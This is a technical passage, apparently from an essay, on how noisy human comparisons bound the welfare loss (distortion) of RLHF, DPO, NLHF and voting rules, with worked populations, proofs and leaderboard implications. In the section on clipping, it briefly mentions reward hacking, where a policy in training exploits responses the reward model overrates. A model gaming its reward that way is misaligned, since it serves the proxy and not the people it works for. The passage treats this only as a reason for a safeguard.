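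The factor does not depend on the number of responses. The improvement over elections comes from the noise in people's choices, not from stricter rules about utilities. Gölz and colleagues require only that each utility lie between 0 and 1, which is weaker than the usual assumptions about voters. As β grows and choices become more reliable, the factor approaches β/2, so it grows without limit.

So far the factor covers one pair of responses. It also applies to a whole policy if that policy wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against the best policy. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) meets this condition because it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. RLHF and DPO can exceed the factor.

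### A population that defeats every method

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better factor when each user makes one comparison. Their proof uses a population like this one, at β = 4.6, with one special response, a, and a large number of others:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of every other response |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.187 | 0.081 |

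The minority picks a over another response 99% of the time, and the majority picks it 38.7% of the time. The win rate of a is therefore

0.187 × 0.990 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 0.50

Nobody has a preference among the other responses, so comparisons between them also split evenly. Every comparison in the dataset is therefore a fair coin toss, and no amount of data can show that response a is worth 2.3 times as much as any other.

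Given these coin tosses, any method gives at least one of the m responses a probability of 1/m or less. The data would look the same whichever response was the special one, a, so this low-probability response might be a. With 100 responses, the policy then averages at most 0.082, and the distortion is about 2.3.

A method can do better when there are few responses. If a has only one rival, giving each response half the time yields an average of 0.134 and a distortion of 1.4. The loss therefore depends somewhat on the number of responses, but it levels off below 2.34 rather than growing like √m.

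To reach the exact limit, shrink the majority's stake from 0.1 to a smaller number ε, and choose the size of the minority so that every win rate stays at 50%. The ratio of the averages is then

A(a) / A(other) = (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (ε(σ(β) − 1/2))

For small ε the numerator is close to βε/4, so the ratio for this population approaches S/s. This is exactly the factor from the linearisation lemma, so no algorithm can improve the worst case.

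Letting developers choose each pair based on earlier answers does not help either. Brodkey and colleagues extend the result to this case and to any number of comparisons.

The restriction to one comparison per user matters because the pattern across one person's answers could reveal which response is special. When users make several comparisons, the proof covers only methods that give a probability of at most 1/m to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses the majority vote against every other response. Raising the majority's stake from 0.1 to 0.101 is enough to turn response a into a Condorcet loser. It now wins only 49.9% of its comparisons, so these methods give it almost no probability, although it is still worth more than twice as much as any alternative.

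RLHF, DPO and NLHF all belong to this class when they are free to move away from the reference policy. In this population, the best choice loses every contest, so a rule that never elects such an option excludes it. Most respected voting rules have this restriction, which seems like a basic requirement.

### What the ratio depends on

A ratio of utilities depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with x and y changes the ratio from 0.30/0.14, or 2.14, to 0.80/0.64, or 1.25. Choices stay the same because they depend only on gaps in utility. This addition takes some utilities above 1, but a similar change can stay within the range. Adding 0.8 to only the majority's utilities raises them from 0 for x and 0.2 for y to 0.8 and 1, which makes the averages 0.86 and 0.70 and the ratio 1.23. The absolute loss is 0.16 in all three versions.

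The score therefore depends heavily on whether a utility of zero means "useless" or only "the worst answer on the list", and comparison data cannot show which. A distortion of 2.34 is alarming if most users get almost nothing from the model. But if even a poor answer is worth 0.8 out of 1, no response can be more than 1.25 times as good as another, and the bound of 2.34 is far too pessimistic.

The worst ratios also come with small absolute losses. At β = 4.6, the population that defeats every method gives these figures as the majority's stake varies:

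| Majority's stake | Share of users in the minority | Average utility of a | Average utility of the others | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| 0.37 | 41.4% | 0.414 | 0.217 | 1.91 | 0.197 |

In the first row, the ratio is almost as bad as it can be, but the average user loses only about one hundredth of the scale. For this family of populations, the absolute loss is largest in the third row. Someone who cared about the total benefit lost would worry more about that row, even though it has the lowest distortion.

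A result by Brodkey and colleagues avoids the choice of zero. They measure how far each user's utility falls short of the utility of that user's favourite response, a gap that stays the same when a constant is added to all of the user's utilities. They then put these shortfalls into the linearisation inequality in place of the utilities. If no other allowed policy beats a given policy on average, the given policy's average shortfall is at most S/s times that of the best policy.

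In all three versions of the example with x and y, the average shortfall is 0.14 if everyone gets x and 0.30, or 2.14 times as much, if everyone gets y, so the problem does not come from the choice of zero point. If one allowed policy can give every user their favourite response, the best policy has no shortfall, and the bound implies that the trained policy has none either. The unavoidable loss therefore depends on people having different favourites.

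The factor of 2.34 also assumes that every user has the same β. If β instead varies between 1 and 4.6, the straight-line argument still works, but it has to divide the steepest slope of the most reliable users, 4.6/4, by the shallow slope of the least reliable ones, σ(1) − 1/2. The factor then rises to about 5. It gets that high when the minority with a lot at stake chooses carelessly and the almost indifferent majority chooses carefully. Since 4.6 is itself an assumed value, 2.34 is best read as an illustration.

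Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time. Halpern and colleagues note that a real reward model has to generalise to responses, prompts and users that are missing from its comparison data. Distortion does not measure errors in that generalisation, so a method with a distortion of 1 could still serve its users badly.

The worst case occurs in populations where a small group has a lot at stake and a large group hardly cares. This is plausible, since the college-application chatbot and its low-income students fit the description, but the theory doesn't show how many prompts are like that.

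Halpern and colleagues' definition of distortion is more useful to a developer who already has data. It fixes the observed win rates and takes the worst case only over populations that could have produced them. If one response beats every other by more than 62–38 and β is 4.6, it must have the highest average utility, so a policy that always gives it loses nothing. If all the win rates are near 50%, the full factor applies. The same dataset can contain prompts of both kinds.

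### Distances instead of utilities

We can get better guarantees by restricting what people's preferences can look like. Work on metric distortion represents voters and options as points in a space, where the distance between a voter and an option measures how poorly the option suits that voter. It then compares options by their total distance from all voters. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is enough to give constant guarantees even when voters submit only rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the best rule that always names a single winner has a distortion of 3, however many options there are.

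Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise to this setting. In their main example, a voter at distance d(A) from option A and d(B) from option B ranks A first with probability

1 / (1 + (d(A)/d(B))^θ)

where a higher θ means more reliable choices. With θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from B as from A ranks A higher four times in five. Only the ratio of the distances matters, so doubling them all changes nothing, whereas doubling all the gaps in the model of Gölz and colleagues makes choices more reliable.

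Noise helps some voting rules and hurts others. It helps a rule that uses all the pairwise comparisons far more than a rule that uses only first places. At θ = 2 and with many voters, the distortion of Copeland, the rule that counts majority contests won, falls from 5 to at most 2. Random Dictator, which picks the favourite of one random voter, has a distortion of 3 when votes are exact. With noise, its distortion is at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2, where m is the number of options, or at least 6 for 101 options. The distortion rises because the small chances that a voter puts one of many poor options first add up. Borda's distortion is 2m − 1 with exact votes. With noise, it stays constant as m grows for θ up to 2, but increases with m above that.

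The triangle inequality is hard to defend for a chatbot's answers. It implies that if one user is close to responses A and B, and a second user is close to A, then that second user can't be far from B. But two people can love the same curry recipe and still differ completely about a satay recipe because one is allergic to peanuts. Gölz and colleagues allow such preferences, which is one reason to prefer their measure for language models, despite its trouble with zero.

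### Features instead of free utilities

Another restriction is that utilities depend on features of the responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) describes each response by d non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as the shares of advice, sympathy and warning in it. Each user has a weight for each feature, also adding up to 1, and the utility of a response is the sum of each feature times its weight. Users submit rankings without noise. The best randomised rule then has a distortion of order √d, regardless of the number of responses. For rules that name a single winner, the best possible distortion lies between orders d² and d³.

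The rule behind the d³ bound shortlists the response that has the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote among the shortlisted responses, of which there are at most d. Every user gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. The researchers assume that each user's list of weights is a mixture of the responses' feature lists, so some response must have at least 1/d of that feature. The response shortlisted for that feature has at least as much, so it is worth at least 1/d² to the user. The winner gets at least 1/d of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/d³. No response can average more than 1, which gives the d³ bound.

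This setting is attractive for language models because adding a paraphrase with the same features adds no new dimension, so the guarantee stays the same. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is an instance of linear social choice whenever utilities are linear in this way, which makes the setting more widely relevant.

The guarantee is still weak unless a few features capture what people care about. With 1,000 features, √d is about 32, and even with 16 it is 4, compared with 2.34 for noisy choices at β = 4.6. These figures are only roughly comparable, because √d leaves out a constant factor and the two models make different assumptions about utilities.

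The two approaches also use different evidence, since noisy choices contain information about how strongly people feel and features about which responses are alike. In the population that defeats every method, all the responses except a are worth the same to everyone, as paraphrases of a single answer would be. A developer who could see this from the texts would treat them as one response and give response a half the time. The comparisons would still split evenly, but the distortion would fall from 2.3 to 1.4.

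## RLHF and DPO when free to leave the reference policy

At β = 4.6, any method can lose a factor of 2.34 on some population. RLHF and DPO can lose more, which is easiest to see without the KL limit. The policy then puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward. Fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, so this response is the Borda winner.

No sensible developer trains a model without a KL limit, since the reward model is unreliable for responses far from those it learnt from. The limit controls how far training moves the model, so Gölz and colleagues consider training without it to see where the model is heading. If the Borda winner is a poor response, a limit can at best slow the model's progress towards it.

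### Why the loss is bounded

Borda's distortion is infinite when voters submit exact rankings, but noisy choices make it finite. Gölz and colleagues prove this by applying the linearisation lemma twice. Here w is the Borda winner, a is the response with the highest average utility, and A(μ) is the average utility of a response drawn from the comparison distribution, or the typical quality of what annotators see. As before, S = β/4 and s = σ(β) − 1/2.

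The lemma bounds the win rate of one response against another. Averaging it over opponents drawn from μ turns win rates into Borda scores:

B(w) − 1/2 ≤ S·A(w) − s·A(μ)

B(a) − 1/2 ≥ s·A(a) − S·A(μ)

Since w has the highest Borda score, B(w) ≥ B(a), and the two lines combine into

S·A(w) + (S − s)·A(μ) ≥ s·A(a)

This doesn't yet limit the loss, because A(μ) might be large while A(w) is tiny. But every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average Borda score, weighted by μ, is 1/2. The highest score must be at least that. Putting B(w) ≥ 1/2 into the first line gives

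A(μ) ≤ (S/s)·A(w)

and substituting this into the combined inequality gives

A(a) / A(w) ≤ (S/s)²

At β = 4.6 the bound is 2.34 squared, or about 5.5, so the Borda winner's average utility is at least 18% of the best average utility. For large β the bound grows like β²/4.

If the developer draws the comparisons from the reference policy, A(μ) is the model's average utility before preference optimisation. Training that is free to leave the reference policy can then lower this average, but by a factor of at most 2.34, according to the inequality for A(μ).

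It can come close to that factor. In the population that defeats every method, with the majority's stake at 0.101, the best response narrowly loses every comparison. If the reference policy almost always gives that response, RLHF trains the model to stop giving it, and average utility falls from about 0.187 before training to 0.082 after.

All of this assumes unlimited data. With n annotators, the guarantee weakens by an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The error grows with the number of responses, and it grows quickly if some of them rarely appear in comparisons. Asking each annotator for more comparisons helps only up to a point, after which the developer needs more annotators, because the proof allows one person's answers to be perfectly correlated. Most of a language model's possible responses never appear in the data, so the finite-sample result in effect describes choosing from a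 short list.

### A population in which the Borda winner is wrong

Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which Borda loses more than the unavoidable factor. This one follows their recipe at β = 4.6, with rounded numbers:

| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 13.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 67.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average utility | 0.251 | 0.187 | 0.088 |

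Suppose b makes up 96% of the responses the developer samples, and a and c make up 2% each. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or c are then against b, so their Borda scores depend mainly on how often they beat b. Response a wins 50.03% of those comparisons and c wins 50.7%. The Borda scores are 0.506 for c, 0.502 for a and 0.500 for b, so RLHF always gives c, even though a would give users 2.85 times as much benefit.

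When annotators compare a with c directly, a wins 57% of the time. But fewer than one in a thousand comparisons are between a and c, so they hardly affect the scores. Response c stays ahead as long as b makes up more than about 90% of the sample.

The construction combines two errors, both caused by under-counting strong preferences. When users compare b and c, a minority with a strong preference narrowly loses to a majority with a weak one. When they compare a and b, 18.7% prefer b by 0.4, 13.9% prefer a by 1, and the rest are indifferent. The first group picks b 86% of the time and the second picks a 99% of the time, so a and b nearly tie even though a is worth a third more on average. Because almost everything is compared with b, the two errors multiply.

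To get the largest loss from this design, shrink the majority's stake towards zero, as in the proof of the unavoidable loss, and adjust the group sizes to keep the contests with b close to even. If γ is the amount by which b's supporters prefer it to a, the distortion approaches

(S/s) × (1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2) / (σ(β) − 1/2))

The factor S/s comes from the contest between b and c, and the bracket comes from the contest between a and b. At β = 4.6, the bracket reaches its maximum of 1.34 when γ is about 0.43, which makes the distortion about 3.15.

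The bracket approaches 2 as choices become more reliable. At β = 100, for example, b's supporters could value a at 0.954 and b at 1 and still pick b 99% of the time. If a second group of almost the same size values a at 1 and b at 0, the two responses tie, even though a's average value is almost twice b's. Since S/s is close to β/2, the total loss is close to β, or twice the unavoidable loss.

Sampling every response equally doesn't remove the problem, because adding many copies of b still has the same effect on the scores as sampling b more often.

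### What remains between β and β²

These results left a wide gap at large β between the loss of about β that some populations suffer and the upper bound of about β²/4. Alipour and Goyal (2026) close most of this gap in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* by proving that Borda's distortion is at most 2S/s.

Their improvement comes from using the fact that w and a face the same opponents. Imagine a response that is worth nothing to anyone, and let C be its average win rate against opponents drawn from μ. Because σ is never steeper than S, the utility of w can lift its score above this baseline by at most S·A(w):

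B(w) ≤ C + S·A(w)

For a, the corresponding lower bound is

B(a) ≥ C + s·(A(a) − A(μ))

The inequality in the second line holds on average because it holds for each user and each opponent y. If the user likes a at least as much as y, a wins with probability at least 1/2 plus s times the gap, while the worthless response wins at most half the time. If the user prefers y, the gap is negative, and a still does at least as well as the worthless response.

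Since B(w) ≥ B(a), the baseline C cancels and leaves S·A(w) ≥ s·(A(a) − A(μ)). The earlier proof also showed that S·A(w) ≥ s·A(μ). Adding the two inequalities gives the new bound, 2S·A(w) ≥ s·A(a). Alipour and Goyal note that it also holds under unequal sampling.

The squared bound is still the better one when β is below about 3.8. Taking the smaller of the two bounds gives this picture:

| β | Loss no method can avoid | Borda's loss in the population above, at its worst | Upper bound on Borda's loss |
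|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

For large β, the last two columns both approach β, so little uncertainty about the worst case remains. At β = 4.6, the worst case is between 3.15 and 4.69, so RLHF without a KL limit guarantees somewhere between 21% and 32% of the best average utility. It would guarantee 43% if the unavoidable loss were the only loss.

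Keeping only the majority label for each pair, which makes the rewards follow the Copeland rule, would fix the example with a, b and c because a beats both others. But it doesn't improve the general guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2S/s for Copeland. They also construct an example in which three responses beat one another in a cycle and a tie-break selects one that is worse than the best by a factor close to β.

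Some of the loss may come from always giving the same response. Alipour and Goyal show that, for large β, any rule that picks a single winner from win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β, whereas NLHF, which can mix responses, achieves about 0.5β. They leave open how well the best single-winner rule could do.

Pairwise comparisons still have a large advantage over asking people to pick one favourite from a long list. Suppose there are 100 responses, and 2.1% of users value one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that one at 0 and the other 99 at 1. Under Plackett–Luce, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, the small group picks its favourite about half the time at β = 4.6. That response therefore gets just over 1% of all votes, and the others get just under 1% each. It wins under plurality, though Borda would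 rank it last, and its average utility is 0.021 when any of the others would have given 0.979.

### Leaderboards

The same reasoning applies to public leaderboards that rank models by Bradley–Terry scores. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The models take the place of responses, and each "user" is a random visitor with a random prompt. Gölz and colleagues infer that, for large β, another listed model could be nearly β times as useful to the average visitor as the top-ranked one. At β = 4.6, Alipour and Goyal's bound caps this ratio at 4.7. These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the actual ratio. Gölz and colleagues were also concerned that Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often, because the loss can be unbounded under some ways of pairing models.

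Arena has partly addressed the sampling concern. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, an improved scheme introduced in July 2025 gives less weight to battles that appear more often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, describes sampling as typically uniform, with extra battles for new and leading models, and claims that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however battles are sampled. But when voters disagree, the scores depend on which opponents are included and how much weight each gets. Equal weights are one reasonable choice, but they let a company shift the ranking by listing many similar models, much as oversampling would. Arena also added corrections for two voting biases in May 2026, but it still fits Bradley–Terry scores, and reweighting can't recover how much each voter cared. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large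 Language Model Rankings* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first.

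## RLHF and DPO when held close to the reference policy

A KL limit can stop training from moving the policy all the way to a poor response, but it also restricts which responses the policy can choose between, and RLHF may have fitted the rewards of exactly those responses badly. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, whereas without a limit it is at most roughly β when β is large. DPO has the same problem, since the two methods are equivalent in their setting.

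### A good response that the policy can't reach

Their construction needs only three responses. This version uses β = 5:

| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Response c is by far the best, a is a weak substitute for most users, and b suits only a few. Suppose the developer samples c 150 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the comparisons that involve a or b are then against c, and both usually lose:

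p(b ≻ c) = 0.03 × 0.9933 + 0.97 × 0.0067 = 0.036

p(a ≻ c) = 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.0180 = 0.032

So b is chosen over c slightly more often than a is, although a is worth more than six times as much to the average user. The majority consider both a and b much worse than c, so their choices fall on the flat end of the logistic curve. Replacing b with a raises a majority member's chance of choosing the response over c only from 0.7% to 1.8%, whereas replacing a with b raises a minority member's chance from 50% to 99%.

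When annotators compare a and b directly, a wins 71% of the time. But only about one sampled pair in 11,500 consists of a and b, so these comparisons carry little weight. The Borda scores are 0.041 for b and 0.040 for a. With c's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are −3.32 for b and −3.35 for a, which implies that b beats a 50.7% of the time, when it actually does so 29% of the time. Gölz and colleagues explain that no set of rewards can match all three win rates, so the fit loses accuracy on the pair that is rarely sampled.

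Without a KL limit, this mistake does no harm, because RLHF picks c, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. Now suppose that the reference policy splits its probability evenly between a and b and almost never gives c, and that the KL limit τ is log 2, or about 0.69. This is just enough to move all the probability to a or to b, but far too little to make c common. RLHF then picks b, which has a higher reward than a. Users get an average utility of 0.03 when they could have had 0.194, which is 6.5 times as much. The average was 0.112 before training, so training has made the model much worse for them.

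The loss grows very fast as users' choices become more reliable. At β = 10, suppose 0.02% of users value only b, while everyone else values a at 0.1 and c at 1. Response b again gets a higher reward than a if the developer samples c at least 21,000 times as often as a or b. The average values are 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, so RLHF can lose a factor of 500 in average value.

If we make the majority's interest in a smaller and adjust the size of the minority to match, the ratio between a and b in this design approaches

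(σ(β) − 1/2) / (β σ(β)(1 − σ(β)))

For large β this is close to e^β/(2β). It is about 10.8 at β = 4.6 and about 1,100 at β = 10. Without a KL limit, RLHF could lose at most a factor of 4.7 at β = 4.6 and a factor of 10 at β = 10.

The full proof by Gölz and colleagues uses the same utilities, with the majority valuing a at 1/β, but looser constants. The minority makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of users, and instead of sampling c more often, the developer samples uniformly from a list of responses with at least 4e^β copies of c. With those group sizes, the loss is a factor of 3 at β = 5 and 220 at β = 10.

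### How rare the best response has to be

The example depends on two unusual conditions. At β = 5, the developer has to sample c at least 109 times as often as a or b, because otherwise the direct comparisons move a back to first place. The reference policy also has to give c a probability close to zero.

To see how close to impossible, write ε for the reference policy's probability of c. Raising c's probability to q uses up roughly q log(1/ε) of the KL limit, so with τ = log 2 the policy can give c at most about

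log 2 / log(1/ε)

of the time. This is 1% if ε is 10⁻³⁰, and still 0.1% if ε is 10⁻³⁰⁰. RLHF will use that opportunity, since the fitted reward of c is 3.3 higher than b's, and b's is only 0.03 higher than a's. It shifts probability from a to b in earnest only when there is almost nothing to gain from c. Solving for the policy that RLHF reaches with τ = log 2 gives:

| Reference probability of c | Trained probability of b | Trained probability of a | Trained probability of c | Average utility | Loss factor |
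|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 52% | 44% | 3.7% | 0.137 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 63% | 36% | 1.0% | 0.099 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 87% | 13% | 0.2% | 0.052 | 3.7 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 0.030 | 6.4 |

When ε is one in ten billion, RLHF loses less than the 2.5 that no method can avoid at this β, and training improves the model. The full loss occurs only when the reference probability is about 10⁻³⁰⁰. Sampling c even more often widens the gap between the rewards of a and b to at most 0.116, and a reference probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷ is then enough for the full loss. The theorem is still valid, because it requires only that some sufficiently small ε exists, but how small ε must be matters for how worried a developer should be.

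A looser limit also helps. With ε = 10⁻³⁰ and τ = 10, RLHF gives c about 15% of the time and the loss factor falls to 1.4. Brodkey and colleagues note that a limit has no effect once it reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability. Here that threshold is about 69.

It is normal for a language model to give a single long answer a probability as low as 10⁻³⁰. A 100-word answer has about that probability if the model gives each word a probability of one half. But in the example, all answers of c's kind, in every wording, must have a total probability that low. A developer could draw a billion samples from such a model without seeing one of these answers. Yet they would have to make up 99% of the responses shown to annotators, so those responses could only have come from somewhere other than the model.

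RLHF also doesn't cause most of the users' loss in this example. They would get 0.97 from c, but no method can give them that much while staying within the limit. The bad reward reduces what they get by another 0.164. Distortion includes all of this reduction because it is measured only against policies within the limit.

### Pairs that are not drawn independently

The analysis so far assumes that the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues also allow schemes that draw them jointly, such as always comparing one model's answers with another's, and prove that RLHF's distortion is then unbounded. For any β, however low, there is a population and a sampling scheme that make the loss arbitrarily large.

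Extending the three-response example shows how this happens. Suppose annotators compare a only with c and b only with c, apart from a negligible number of other pairs. The fitted rewards now reproduce the win rate of each pair that annotators see, and b still ranks above a. Now suppose there is a fourth response, d, which the 97% value at 0.0123 and the 3% value at 0, and which annotators compare only with b. The 97% prefer d very slightly and the 3% prefer b strongly, so d wins 50.01% of the time and gets a higher reward than b, although d's average utility is only 0.012.

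The next link works like the one from a to b. Response f has a utility of 1 for 0.09% of users and 0 for the rest, so its average utility is 0.0009. Annotators never compare f with d, but they compare both with a second excellent response, which has a utility of 0 for those same 0.09% of users and 1 for everyone else. Response f wins slightly more often than d against that response, so it gets a higher reward than d.

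The reward rises at every step from a to b to d to f, while the average utility falls from 0.194 to 0.0009, a factor of about 215. Adding more links of the same two kinds can make this factor arbitrarily large. If the reference policy gives these four responses but practically never the excellent ones, RLHF moves towards the end of the chain. Independent draws would limit how far the rewards of a and f can go wrong, because both would be compared with the same mix of opponents, but here they have no opponent in common.

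NLHF compares responses directly and needs no single scale of rewards, so its guarantee holds for any way of drawing pairs.

### When annotators compare the model's own answers

Gölz and colleagues called it a pressing open question how badly RLHF can do when the comparison distribution μ is the same as the reference policy π₀. Oko and colleagues address this question for RLHF with clipped rewards. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under μ and its probability under π₀. Their bounds depend on the strength of the KL penalty. In a regime they call representative, the distortion is of order β times B, ignoring logarithmic factors, and of order β when μ and π₀ match.

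No method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2 for large β, so a guarantee of order β is the best possible up to a constant factor. Oko and colleagues go further in their lay summary, claiming that RLHF with matched distributions can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That is true relative to what other methods can guarantee, but at β = 4.6 even the best guarantee allows a distortion of 2.34, and a constant of 2 or 3 in front of β would matter a great deal.

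The inequalities used earlier for the Borda rule give a simple reason why matching helps. Suppose μ = π₀. RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that rises with its reward, and rewards have the same order as Borda scores. The trained policy π therefore has an average Borda score at least as high as the reference policy's. The reference policy's average is exactly 1/2, because it produced both sides of every comparison. The linearisation lemma then gives

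1/2 ≤ average Borda score of π ≤ 1/2 + S·A(π) − s·A(π₀)

and therefore

A(π₀) ≤ (S/s)·A(π)

where S = β/4 and s = σ(β) − 1/2 as before. With matched sampling, then, training can't reduce average utility by more than a factor of S/s, whatever the KL limit. At β = 5 that factor is 2.53. In the three-response example, training reduced it by a factor of 3.7, from 0.112 to 0.03, which could happen only because annotators were mostly judging something the model doesn't say.

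For IPO, the one-step method that maximises the expected Borda score, we can also compare the trained policy with the best allowed policy, π*. IPO's policy has the highest average Borda score within the KL limit, so the argument by Alipour and Goyal works for whole policies as well as for single responses. It gives

S·A(π) ≥ s·(A(π*) − A(π₀))

Rearranging the inequality above gives S·A(π) ≥ s·A(π₀), and adding this yields 2S·A(π) ≥ s·A(π*). So for every KL limit, IPO with matched sampling has a distortion of at most 2S/s, which is 4.7 at β = 4.6.

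This proof doesn't carry over to RLHF and DPO, because they maximise the fitted reward, which has the same order as the Borda score but different spacing. Near the ends of the scale, a small difference in win rate becomes a large difference in reward. Under a tight KL limit, this spacing affects which improvements justify the divergence they require. Gölz and colleagues name this as the main technical difficulty in bounding RLHF's distortion.

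### What clipping changes

Clipping keeps rewards within a fixed range by setting any reward outside it to the nearest bound. Developers have their own reason to clip rewards, since a policy in training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) discusses clipping and rescaling as existing remedies for this problem, so Oko and colleagues' assumption has some basis in practice.

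In the three-response example, if the developer sets the floor at 3 below c's reward, responses a and b, which were 3.35 and 3.32 below, get the same reward. This removes a distinction that the data could not support, so RLHF leaves a and b evenly balanced and uses its KL limit to make c more likely. Average utility stays at 0.112 or slightly above, and the loss factor is at most about 1.7. A floor at 4 below c would change nothing, so the benefit depends on where the developer sets it. A floor that is too high would also erase real differences between responses that most users dislike.

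The result by Oko and colleagues doesn't cover RLHF without clipping, and the bound of order β·B can't hold for it at every penalty weight. We can show this with the construction by Gölz and colleagues if we keep their group sizes, let annotators see c almost all the time and increase β. The rewards of a and b then fall below c's by nearly β, but the gap between them stays at about 0.35. A penalty weight λ of 0.35/β is then small enough to move practically all the probability from a to b. The policy still almost never produces c as long as log(1/ε) is about 3β².

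B has to grow only like β², and β·B like β³, while RLHF's loss grows like e^β/(10β). At β = 20 the loss is a factor of about 2.4 million and β·B is 24,000. An exponential eventually overtakes any power of β, so the bound fails for large β even if it is loosened by a constant or logarithmic factor. For the bound to hold, it must depend partly on clipping or a stronger penalty.

This is more a limit on the theorem's scope than a sign of trouble for real models. At β = 20, annotators almost never choose the worse answer, even when the other is only slightly better. At β = 5, with the group sizes from the proof, RLHF loses at most a factor of about 3 in this construction, far less than β·B.

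The three-response example is also an extreme case of the problem that Halpern and colleagues warn about when the penalty is weak. If λ is about 0.005, a gap of 0.03 between a and b moves almost all of the probability to b. At λ = 0.1, the same gap would shift an even split only to 57–43 in favour of b.

### Where the compared answers come from

*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) follows the textbook account of RLHF, in which the fine-tuned model that generates the pairs for labellers to judge later serves as the reference policy. If developers do exactly this, μ equals π₀, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution. The example with a, b and c then can't arise, because labellers would rarely see c and the comparisons between a and b would determine the order.

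Many projects instead take their comparisons from an existing dataset. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, for instance, reports training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on two public datasets whose answers came from other models. HH-RLHF contains answers from Anthropic's models, and the second dataset, a version of UltraFeedback, contains answers from many different models.

Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this when they introduced DPO. They point out that developers would rather reuse public preference data than collect their own, and that the model behind the data may not be available to serve as the reference policy. Their remedy is to fine-tune the new model on the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference. This raises the reference probability of the preferred answers, so a policy held close to the reference could again give an answer like c.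 It helps less with the rejected answers, and it can't add comparisons between answers that the new model gives but the dataset lacks.

The size of B in such cases depends on what counts as one response. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens (word fragments), and the model that wrote it gave each token a log probability 0.2 higher, on average, than the reference policy does. The difference over the whole answer is 80. At β = 4.6, β·B is 368, which makes the guarantee worthless. If we instead count all the wordings that users would find equally good as one response, the two models may give that group similar probabilities, and B could be close to zero. Grouping makes more sense for this question, since Gölz and colleagues merge identical copies in their own proof, but the probability of a group of texts is hard to compute.

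Mismatch can also develop when a developer collects comparisons in rounds. After the first round of training, the new comparisons come from an updated model, but the reference policy may still be the old model. For a policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly, the log ratio to the reference policy is r(x)/λ − log Z, so its size is at most the range of the rewards divided by λ. With rewards that span 3 points and λ = 0.1, B could be as high as 30. Making the updated model the new reference policy removes the mismatch but lets the model drift further from the original with each round.

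Some schemes deliberately draw the two responses from different sources. Brodkey and colleagues study a scheme that takes one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining candidates, which concentrates comparisons on answers the model is likely to give. This suits their method, which doesn't involve fitting a reward. A developer who fitted a reward to such pairs would lose the protection of independent draws.

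The mismatch differs between PPO and DPO. PPO generates new responses throughout training and scores them with the reward model, so by the end it relies on scores for responses unlike those that annotators judged. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the additional error that this shift causes, which comes from the reward model's limited accuracy. The loss in the three-response example, by contrast, remains even if the fit uses unlimited data.

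DPO trains only on the recorded answers, and its loss depends on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer. It can therefore reduce the loss by making both less likely, and the data doesn't determine which other responses become more likely instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* describes how probability can gradually shift to responses that are missing from the dataset and that people would not prefer. The paper proposes multiplying the training objective by a ratio that accounts for the reference policy's distribution.

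In principle, this weighting would help in the three-response example. If each comparison counted in proportion to how likely the reference policy is to give both answers, c would lose almost all its influence and a would rank first. But the developer would need comparisons between a and b to reweight. A million sampled pairs would include about 87 of them, which is enough to show that a wins. Real datasets usually have one or a few comparisons for each prompt, so the ranking of the model's own answers depends on how the reward model or policy generalises from other prompts, which the theory leaves out.

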